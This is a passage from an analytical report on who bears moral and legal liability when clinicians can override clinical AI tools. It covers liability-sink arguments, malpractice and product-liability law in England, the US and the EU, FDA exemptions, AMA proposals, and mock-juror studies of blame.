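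The procedures done with AI add to the doubt. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI increases detection, yet the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had before it was introduced. Loss of skill could explain this if the AI made up for only half of the loss. A heavier workload or healthier patients would explain it just as well, because either would lower detection in the later procedures, both with and without AI.

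A randomised study could distinguish between these explanations. A hospital could randomly give half its doctors AI for a year, keep workloads similar, and have all the doctors do procedures without AI at the start and end. The MASAI trial doesn't answer the question because it didn't measure how well its radiologists read mammograms without AI afterwards.

Until someone runs such a study, a hospital with the norepinephrine tool could switch off the tool's recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and have an independent panel review the doses doctors chose. If those doses became less appropriate from year to year, while doses in a comparable unit without the tool did not, the hospital would have good reason to think its doctors were losing the skill they need to override the tool.

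## Who answers for harm when a clinician could have overridden the system

People are usually morally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have understood what was going wrong. A clinician who can reject an AI system's recommendation has some control, but she may not be able to tell which recommendations are wrong.

### Control and understanding

Habli and colleagues argue that AI weakens both conditions. Clinicians have less control over an AI system's decisions than over their own, and they know less about how it makes them. The same is true of the safety engineers who assess these systems, so blaming them instead doesn't solve the problem.

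Suppose two doctors each accept the dosing tool's recommendation to double the norepinephrine from 0.15 to 0.30, and both patients have a kinked arterial line. The first doctor is covering 20 beds alone at night, and her screen shows the blood pressure only as a number. The second has time to look, and the monitor beside him shows a flattened pressure wave, a familiar sign of a faulty line. Both could have overridden the tool, but the second doctor is much more to blame because he had a realistic chance of noticing the error.

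*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes cases in which people overlook this difference. Elish compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argued that blaming them alone hid how automation had shaped their skills and the situation they faced.

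*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the debate about autonomous weapons and sets two necessary conditions for people to keep control of such machines. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that someone can always trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

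The dosing tool fails the tracking condition when it treats a kinked line as a fall in blood pressure, and a doctor's signature on the order doesn't change that. Tracing is easy to satisfy on paper, since every order has a name on it. But the full account also requires that the person be able to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible. That person might be the engineer who decided that the tool would receive the pressure number but not the wave. The two conditions help identify who could fairly answer for a harm, but not how to divide the compensation when an engineer, a hospital manager and a doctor could all have prevented it.

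### How a clinician becomes a liability sink

A liability sink is a person who absorbs liability for a system's errors while having little control over them. The name comes from the heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that the usual design of clinical AI puts doctors in this position:

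1. The AI analyses a patient's electronic data and recommends a treatment. The clinician can accept the recommendation or replace it with her own decision.
2. She is poorly placed to judge it. If a diabetes tool recommends insulin, for example, she may not know that the tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Its advice may also make her doubt her own assessment.
3. National Health Service guidance in England still requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision, and warns that this person may be legally accountable for it.
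4. If the patient is harmed, suing the clinician is easier and cheaper than suing the company that made the AI.
5. The clinician can ask a court to make the company contribute, but she must first establish that the company is liable too. The company may also have excluded such claims in its contract.

Companies have a commercial reason to leave the final decision to a clinician. Lawton and colleagues point out that software reaches the market faster and more cheaply if its maker presents it as support for a clinician instead of as a diagnostic tool. The doctor's final decision therefore serves partly to ease the software through regulation, whether or not it catches many errors.

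Lawton and colleagues compare the doctor to someone in a car that can drive itself. In many Tesla collisions, they write, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything. For vehicles that officially count as self-driving, a British Act of 2018 makes the insurer compensate the injured person first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Patients injured by medical AI have no equivalent scheme.

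The liability sink is a prediction based on existing legal rules, and few cases have tested it. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from a US insurer of nurses, reports little evidence so far of claims related to software, but adds that few negligent injuries of any kind lead to a claim. It also warns that the legal rules are underdeveloped and that one error in a system may affect many patients. Lawton runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, and his paper's declaration of interests calls him "a potential liability sink".

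Clinicians can be harmed psychologically as well as financially. After a serious error, some develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and doctors often call these colleagues "second victims". Working out what went wrong can help them recover and prevent the next error. Lawton and colleagues expect this to be harder when nobody can explain the AI's part in the decision, and think many clinicians would learn not to use the AI.

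Lawton and colleagues would also change the design. A diabetes tool could predict each treatment's likely effect on blood tests and the risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. The dosing tool could show the predicted blood pressure in an hour at doses of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. The doctor would still be liable for her decision, but they argue that she should be more comfortable accepting this because she would be weighing evidence instead of checking a machine's answer.

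This is a reasonable aim, but the design would not by itself restore control. If the line is kinked, all three predictions use the same false pressure reading. The experiments on explanations also give little reason to assume that clinicians will notice errors just because they see more information. A hospital would need to plant errors in a simulation and compare the two designs before claiming that the new one gives doctors more control.

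### The risks of following and rejecting advice

Under US malpractice law, a doctor's main protection is the standard of care, meaning the care that a competent doctor in the same specialty would provide. Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this standard to doctors' use of AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), assuming that the patient is injured whenever the doctor makes the wrong choice.

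| What the AI recommends | Is the advice right for this patient? | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | No injury | Injury, and the doctor is liable |
| Standard care | No | Injury, but no liability | No injury |
| Non-standard care | Yes | No injury | Injury, but no liability |
| Non-standard care | No | Injury, and the doctor is liable | No injury |

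The doctor is liable in only two of the eight outcomes, and in both she departed from standard care. Whether she overrode the AI doesn't by itself affect her liability. Price and colleagues concluded that the safest legal use of AI was to confirm what a doctor already planned to do. Using AI only that way would waste much of its value, since an AI that only confirms standard care can't improve on it.

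Suppose a tool recommends non-standard treatment for 100 patients and is right about 95. A doctor who follows all of this advice injures five patients and is liable to all five, while one who rejects it all injures 95 and is liable to none. Under these rules, a doctor who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would reject the advice however accurate the tool became.

If using AI becomes part of standard care, which Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) considers possible, a doctor who overrides the AI's correct advice could be liable for the resulting injury. She could also be liable for following its wrong advice, because a court might still expect a competent doctor to notice an obvious mistake. A consultant psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* compared making decisions with AI under uncertain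 law to "standing on sand".

The table also works less well for the dosing tool than for a drug with an agreed dose. Since the sepsis guidelines don't give a norepinephrine dose at which to start vasopressin, competent doctors could make different choices and all meet the standard. A hospital's own protocol might then become important evidence. If the hospital in de Nadal's study installed a tool that recommended starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.35, a doctor who followed the tool would depart from the hospital's written threshold of 0.25. The hospital could remove this conflict by deciding, before the tool went live, whether the tool or the protocol took priority.

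AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that a team led by Price has also advised physicians to learn when an algorithm is suitable and how much confidence to place in it, and to push for rigorous vetting before a hospital buys one. A doctor can learn about an algorithm herself, but vetting is largely the hospital's job, so it is hard to justify treating her as the only person at fault when the vetting goes wrong.

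### Suing the doctor, the hospital or the software company

An injured patient in England can bring several kinds of claim. Lawton and colleagues explain why the claim against the clinician is usually the most attractive.

| Claim | What the patient must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinician | Her care was below the required standard and caused the injury | Other doctors may defend her decision |
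| Negligence by the hospital itself | The organisation failed, for example by not training staff to use the tool | The patient needs evidence about how the hospital runs |
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the injury | Finding a defect in opaque software takes costly expertise |
| Negligence by the software company | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | The company is further from the injury, so causation is harder to prove |

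English courts have judged doctors by the *Bolam* test since 1957. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have supported her decision, although a court can reject that support if it is illogical. In a case about a dose increase from 0.15 to 0.30, both sides would probably call intensive care doctors to testify on a familiar question about bedside care, and neither side would have to examine how the software works.

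Vicarious liability makes the claim even more attractive. Under this rule, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so the patient can be confident that someone can afford the damages. But Lawton and colleagues emphasise that the court must first find the employee at fault. The doctor therefore has a finding of negligence against her even though the hospital pays.

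Product liability claims should be easier for patients, because they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which governs these claims in England, predates modern software, and software supplied without hardware doesn't seem to count as a product under it. Courts also assess a product's safety at the time of supply, which makes later updates difficult to deal with, and manufacturers can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at that time. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

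If courts ever treated an AI as a member of the clinical team instead of a product, they would have to choose a standard to judge it by. Lawton and colleagues point out that a company that objected to having its system judged against a competent doctor would in effect be admitting that the system was worse than one, and few hospitals would then buy it.

In the United States, malpractice and product liability are mainly matters of state law. A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused an injury. The duty requirement can protect a developer when there is a human in the loop. Many states also allow a manufacturer to meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor (the "learned intermediary") instead of the patient.

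A contract can strengthen this protection. In an Alabama lawsuit over a death after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. If other courts reasoned the same way, a sentence in a licence could protect a developer even if the doctors who used its product had no practical way to check it.

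This is one state's decision, and other courts may be moving the other way. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. His comment was about AI in general, so it may not apply when a licensed doctor made the final decision.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients can't bring most state-law claims about the design of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest form of review. Most AI devices reach the market by a less demanding route, and patients can usually still bring such claims about them.

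Even when a court finds a developer liable, the hospital may have to pay because of an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, advice from the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that AI vendors may resist broad promises to cover a hospital's losses, and recommends that contracts expressly address claims about biased algorithms. A doctor who uses the product may never see these terms, but they can determine whether her employer has a reason to defend her decision or to blame the software.

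### New European rules on software and oversight

Patients in the European Union will soon have a stronger claim against the makers of medical software. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers both standalone software and software built into a machine. As before, a patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the maker was careless.

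Several of the directive's provisions matter when a doctor could have overridden the system:

- A manufacturer's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because somebody else, such as the doctor, also contributed to the injury. National law may still allow the manufacturer to recover part of the money from that person.
- A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. A licence like the one in Alabama would therefore not remove a patient's claim over a defective product.
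- A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer then has to disprove it.
- A manufacturer can be liable for defects that appear after the sale through updates, or through learning that it controls.

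The directive's preamble adds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, which fits device law's priority on safe design. A manufacturer that knew about kinked lines would not escape liability just by telling doctors in the manual to check them.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A wrong recommendation isn't always a defect, because nobody can reasonably expect a dosing tool to be right about every patient. A manufacturer could argue that a tool with a 5% error rate performed as described. It can also generally rely on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. England is outside the EU and has its own Act, and tools already on the European market mostly remain under the old rules.

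The EU has no matching law on liability for careless use of AI. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's law still determines when a doctor or hospital is negligent.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead sets duties that apply before anyone is injured. Article 14 requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent safety assessment, as a dosing tool for septic shock almost certainly would.

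Together, these articles come closer to the moral conditions of control and understanding than a rule that only requires a human in the loop. A hospital that put one doctor in charge of 20 beds and gave her no time to question the tool would struggle to show that it had supported her oversight. The articles are weakest on automation bias. Article 14 requires that people can remain aware of this bias, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still did worse when its advice was faulty. Awareness is not good evidence that oversight is effective, so a regulator should look for measurements of how often clinicians catch the tool's errors and how often they wrongly override it.

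The AI Act's human oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 August 2028. They may never apply directly. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to revise device law would move medical devices into a part of the Act where most requirements, including these, don't apply by themselves. If the EU adopts the proposal in that form, the duty to design for human oversight would depend on whether and how the Commission later writes similar requirements into device law.

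The delay also affects compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect if a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. From August 2028, a patient could argue that a tool nobody could effectively oversee breached Article 14 and was therefore defective. Until then, the patient would have to rely on the general safety requirements of device law, which cover oversight in much less detail.

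### The US test of independent review

In US law, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps to decide whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Since 2016, some software that advises health professionals has been exempt from device rules if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from certain diagnostic tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
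2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended patients, the method, the underlying data and the results of clinical testing in language the user can understand. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unusual patient information. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that offers only one recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate.

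The norepinephrine tool would probably not qualify for the exemption. It analyses a stream of readings from a monitor, and a doctor treating septic shock may not have time to review its recommendation independently. Partly for this reason, the FDA regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device. A tool that suggests blood pressure tablets during a routine appointment would be more likely to qualify.

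The fourth condition has a sensible purpose, since a doctor who can check a recommendation against a published guideline needs less protection from the software. But it depends on what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do, not on how many errors doctors catch. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians heat maps indicating that a model was relying on bones, and some of them still accepted its diagnosis. Software could therefore provide everything the guidance recommends and still mislead many of its users.

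If software meets all four conditions for the exemption, the FDA doesn't review it before sale, so the clinician's own check becomes more important. The FDA doesn't decide who pays after an injury, but a developer could use the same documents in court to argue that it never meant the doctor to rely on the software's advice.

As of November 2026, the FDA was considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring rules that add work regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because hospitals have trouble finding flaws in opaque systems. Both groups are asking to do less of the monitoring themselves. The hospitals' argument is stronger when the defect is inside the model,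 but only a hospital can see whether its own staff have time to check the output.

### Competing views of who should answer

Parsons and Rodman argue that doctors must take responsibility for treatment decisions because patients differ in ways that trials and guidelines don't capture. They say that departing from the technically correct answer "is often good medicine", and somebody has to answer for it. They also think accountability changes how people decide. A doctor who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly, and AI has nothing comparable at stake. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* similarly argues that physicians' accountability discourages complacency and supports patients' trust.

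Their argument is strongest for choices between known risks. If a patient with septic shock already has poor circulation in her fingers, someone has to decide how much more risk to her fingers is worth taking to raise her blood pressure, and explain that decision to her family. The argument is much weaker for technical faults, because a doctor's relationship with the patient doesn't help the doctor discover that the software has misread a sensor.

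Parsons and Rodman, as quoted by UVA Research News, write that ownership is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in what happens. A doctor who approves hundreds of recommendations in a shift may not meet this condition for most of them, even though her name is on every one. A hospital that accepts their view should therefore limit how many AI outputs it asks one person to approve.

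In its October 2026 framework, the AMA proposes splitting responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises clauses that make others cover a vendor's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have little control over how the AI is developed and used (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

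In November, the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or other organisation requires staff to use a particular product, the AMA would hold that organisation responsible for harmful errors.

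The AMA's liability proposals are in some tension with its insistence that AI in patient care stay under physician oversight, because physicians would keep the final say while giving up much of the liability. The two positions can be compatible if people are liable only for what they can control. A doctor might have authority over a treatment but no way to discover that the tool is using incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, a situation the AMA itself describes. The AMA represents physicians and has an interest in the outcome, so legislators should ask how its proposals would affect patients' compensation as well as doctors' liability.

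How much protection the law gave could depend on the words "as intended". If the dosing tool's manual required doctors to confirm every pressure reading at the bedside before accepting a dose, almost any doctor who missed a kinked line would have used the tool incorrectly and lost the protection. A workable law would need to exclude instructions that nobody could follow on a normal shift.

Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist who founded the company behind an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, argues that developers should accept liability for AI that acts without a clinician. In 2018 the system became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised. A clinic can use it with no eye specialist present, so there may be nobody on site who could recognise a wrong result. The AMA adopted a similar policy on autonomous AI in 2019, which calls on developers to carry suitable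 insurance. Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions in Utah, has taken out malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

A developer that accepts liability still has to define what counts as a failure. In the trial that supported its authorisation, the eye system detected 87.2% of patients with disease above a set level of severity, so it missed about one in eight. If the company compensated every missed patient, it would be paying for errors the FDA had known about and accepted. If it paid only when the system performed worse than promised, many patients with missed disease would receive nothing. A compensation fund or insurance scheme could cover them, but somebody would have to decide who pays into it.

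Abràmoff's rule is also harder to apply to systems that keep a human in the loop. It could encourage a developer to add a doctor's approval to a system that works well without one, just to move liability to the doctor. On the A0 to A4 scale, the product would drop from A3 to A2. Patients would be no safer if the doctor approved everything, and the doctor would have less time for other work.

Smith and Fotheringham, whom Lawton and colleagues discuss, propose that clinicians and software companies pool the risk by paying into a joint insurance scheme. Patients would then not need to choose the right defendant. The scheme's effect on safety would depend on the premiums, because a company with a dangerous product would have little financial reason to improve it if it paid the same as a company with a safe one.

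Agyei separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, which helps to clarify the disagreement. After an overdose, a doctor could explain her decision to the family, the hospital could investigate why she was alone, the manufacturer could pay compensation, and the regulator could order a redesign. Parsons and Rodman mostly care about professional accountability, while the AMA and Abràmoff are mainly concerned with legal liability. A doctor could therefore answer for a decision without having to pay for the software's mistake.

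### Which rule rewards safer design

A developer has a financial reason to make its product safer if the improvement costs less than the compensation it would otherwise pay. Let C be the cost of the improvement, n the number of injuries it would prevent, H the compensation for each injury, and s the share that the developer pays. The improvement saves the developer money when:

s × n × H > C

Suppose the developer of the dosing tool could add the pressure wave as an input for $2 million. This would prevent ten injuries over the product's life, each leading to $500,000 in compensation. The improvement is worth making because it prevents $5 million of harm, but the liability rule determines whether the developer would save money by making it.

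| Who pays for the ten injuries | Developer's bill without the improvement | Does the improvement save the developer money? |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor and her employer | $0 | No |
| Doctor, hospital and developer, one third each | $1.67 million | No |
| Whoever was responsible for the part that failed | $5 million | Yes |
| The developer, but only one patient in five claims | $1 million | No |

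In this example, splitting damages equally leaves the developer paying less than the improvement would cost. The hospital and the doctor also pay a third each, though neither can redesign the software. Dividing duties by task works better. If the developer is responsible for detecting false readings, it pays all the damages when it fails to do so. The AMA's proposal for distinct responsibilities could work this way if courts can establish which part failed. The disclosure rules in the EU's directive would help them do that.

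This rule also leaves doctors a reason to be careful. The doctor who ignored a flattened pressure wave on the monitor beside him failed at his own job and would still have to answer for it. Complete immunity for anyone using an approved tool would remove that incentive, although professional discipline and concern for patients would remain.

Contracts can change who pays under any of these rules. If the hospital has promised to cover the developer's losses, the hospital pays the developer's $5 million bill. A large hospital group might demand a lower price or a safer product in return, but a small clinic often has to accept the vendor's standard terms. The AMA has good reason to focus on indemnity clauses, which may matter more than the wording of a new liability law.

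The last row of the table shows why liability can't replace safety regulation. If few injured patients claim, even a fully liable developer may save money by leaving a fault in place. Patients are especially unlikely to claim when they don't know an AI was involved, or when the injury looks like a complication of their illness, as poor circulation in septic shock often would. Higher liability also has drawbacks, since a company that expects large claims might keep a useful tool off the market or raise its price. Device law avoids part of this problem by requiring manufacturers to control foreseeable risks whether or not anyone sues.

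A hospital can divide responsibility without waiting for courts or legislators to settle the question. Before installing the dosing tool, it could agree in the contract that the developer is responsible for detecting implausible pressure readings and the hospital for training and staffing. The doctor would be responsible for acting on warnings that she had time to see. The hospital would also need to record what the tool displayed at each decision to show afterwards which of them had failed.

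## Studies of whom people blame

Clinicians expect to be held responsible for harm that follows an AI's advice, and mock jurors generally judge them more harshly for rejecting correct advice than for following wrong advice. The studies used invented cases, so they show what people expect and say, which may differ from what courts decide.

### Six ways to arrange a consultation

The Shared CAIRE project, based in York and Bradford, studied how AI tools affect the clinicians who use them. In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) compared six arrangements of clinician, patient and AI.

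| Model | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing | Decides with the patient |
| 2. Prevalent | Recommends a treatment | Talks to the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation |
| 3. No recommendation | Highlights useful information, such as the risks of each option | Talks to the patient and decides |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Highlights information and recommends a treatment | Talks to the patient and decides |
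| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | Talks to the patient and agrees a plan | Signs off the plan, or rejects it and arranges a consultation |
| 6. Conversational, for quality | Talks to the patient, then passes on the conversation with information and a recommendation | Talks to the patient as well, then decides |

Twenty-one NHS clinicians took part, from specialty trainees with two years' experience to consultants. Each held three mock consultations in two hours, with actors as patients. Diabetes specialists had to decide whether to start insulin, and obstetricians whether to advise a caesarean section.

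Instead of using a working AI, the researchers wrote its outputs in advance and displayed them in a mock patient record. In each specialty, the AI's advice agreed with clinical guidance in one scenario and conflicted with it in another. In the third, the right choice was unclear, but the AI presented only one option.

Outside clinicians then read transcripts of the consultations and judged the decisions. These clinicians were a rough substitute for the "responsible body" of doctors in the *Bolam* test.

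### Whom the participants held responsible

Every clinician in the study said they would be liable if the patient came to harm. One described an exception, in which the AI read the notes, made the decision and dealt with the patient without any clinician taking part.

The clinicians' actions were consistent with this. Under model 5, every clinician called the patient in instead of signing off the plan the AI had agreed, so the model did not save clinicians time as intended. Fear of blame may not be the only reason they called patients in, since one doctor said she needed more information before anyone made a decision.

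Most of the actors also held the clinician responsible (60% to 91%, depending on the model). They often had no reason to think of the software, because clinicians did not mention an AI in 41 of 53 consultations. That count seems to include the consultations under model 1, which used no AI.

The outside reviewers agreed less with one another about who would be responsible for harm. The most common answer was the clinician, with 30 of 67 answers (45%). Another 18 answers were classed as "other", including seven that it would depend on the harm and four that it would be the hospital trust. Lawton and colleagues list no reviewer who named the company that made the software.

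The report contains several inconsistencies. It gives the number of reviewers as both 28 and 27. The second figure fits better, because each reviewer received three transcripts and there were 81 reviews. In the chart of answers about responsibility, the largest share is 28%, and the five shares add up to only 82%. The text gives the largest share as 45%, which would bring the total to 99%, so the text is probably right. The text also puts 10% of consultations below expectations, while the chart's figures imply at least 14%. These inconsistencies don't change the main finding, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

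### The case for information without recommendations

Clinicians generally preferred model 3, which gave them information but no recommendation. Lawton and colleagues advise hospitals to use only such tools until product liability law changes. Doctors liked having risk figures they would otherwise have had to look up, and several disliked being given a simple answer to a complicated question. Leaving out the recommendation also has a legal advantage, because if a doctor rejects a recommendation and the patient is harmed, a lawyer will ask why.

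The sample is too small to support much of this. Twenty-one clinicians did three consultations each, which averages fewer than two for each of the 36 pairings of a scenario with a model. Each clinician tried only three of the six models, and Lawton and colleagues don't say how many preferred model 3. If eight of ten clinicians who had tried it preferred it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of clinicians in general who would prefer it would run from 44% to 97%.

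Some of the interviews also support the opposite conclusion. One doctor who disagreed with the AI felt guilty and worried that it had "exposed" her, in a consultation that Lawton and colleagues label as model 3. Another said they probably trusted "the one with least information" most, referring to model 2, which gives only a recommendation.

Lawton and colleagues warn that a hospital can also unintentionally turn information into a recommendation by linking a tool's output to a protocol that requires a particular action. Suppose the sepsis tool only displays a forecast that the patient will need 0.30 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the hospital's rule is to add vasopressin at 0.25. The forecast then has much the same effect as a recommendation to prepare vasopressin.

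The advice is reasonable as legal protection for clinicians, but there is no evidence yet that it protects patients, because the study did not compare how many of the AI's errors clinicians caught under each model.

### Mock jurors and a dose of chemotherapy

In their legal analysis, Price and colleagues predicted that a doctor would be liable only for departing from standard care, whatever the AI had advised. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether potential jurors would judge doctors the same way. In March 2020 they gave US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version the doctor's choice harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could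 have made the same decision, so a higher score suggests less liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups. The researchers included physicians because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

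| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Participants analysed | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

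(The article prints 60.07 for the physicians' third score, which must be a slip on a seven-point scale.)

A doctor who rejects the AI's recommendation of the standard dose also departs from standard care, so the second row combines two possible faults. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates them. In 2020, participants rated a dose 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whether the dose was standard (5.77 against 4.55) or non-standard (5.09 against 3.87). They rated the standard dose only 0.68 points higher than the non-standard one when the AI's agreement was held constant. The AI's agreement therefore mattered more to these participants than standard care did, although it has no separate weight in the legal analysis.

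By 2023 both effects had shrunk among US adults, to 0.42 points for the AI's agreement and 0.29 for standard care. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the second experiment also worded its question differently, so the change is hard to interpret. In both years, giving standard care that the AI recommends was the safest choice for a US doctor, as Price and colleagues had also concluded.

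German physicians were on average 0.67 points more lenient than US adults. They rated a doctor who accepted the non-standard dose as highly as one who accepted the standard dose. If court-appointed experts think similarly, a German doctor would have little legal reason to avoid unusual advice from an AI. However, the physicians all came from four academic hospitals, and the sample was smaller than planned.

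Hindsight may explain some of the AI's apparent influence. In these stories the AI was always right when the doctor rejected its advice and always wrong when the doctor accepted it. Participants may have punished doctors for ignoring advice that turned out to be correct, whether it came from an AI or a colleague.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues had 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan and another 682 read about one who missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many sided with the patient against the radiologist.

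| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when no AI was used. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share did not clearly differ from that with no AI.

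Telling participants how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist, probably for a different reason in each case. A careful radiologist will dismiss many flags if half of them are false alarms. And if the AI is wrong about only one in 100 of the scans it clears, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein gave the simpler explanation that people tend to think AI "is magic", and hearing its error rates reminds them that it isn't.

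Disclosing the false alarms lowered the share siding with the patient by only 5.6 percentage points in the cancer case, compared with 24.1 in the brain bleed case. A defence lawyer therefore couldn't count on an error rate to persuade a jury.

In March 2026 the same research group reported an experiment that varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 people read about a bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other they read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care in the first version, compared with 53% in the second.

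The second version is a form of cognitive forcing. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the extra reading reduced the blame without preventing any harm. Hospitals might adopt double reading for legal reasons even if it catches few additional errors. Double reading would also use up some of the time AI is supposed to save. In the Swedish screening trial, for example, AI reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do.

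### What surveys of responsibility show

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 929 UK doctors for a report published in 2024. According to Lawton and colleagues, only 30% clearly understood who would be responsible for an erroneous decision made with AI. In Shared CAIRE, by contrast, every clinician said "me" or something close to it. Both results can be true, because a doctor may be unsure of the law and still expect to be blamed. The Shared CAIRE clinicians had also just made a decision about a patient, which may have made their own responsibility easier to imagine.

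Interviews with German general practice trainees, published in November 2026 as *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, gave a similar result. Most trainees said responsibility stayed with the physician. Three nevertheless admitted to a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by a language model.

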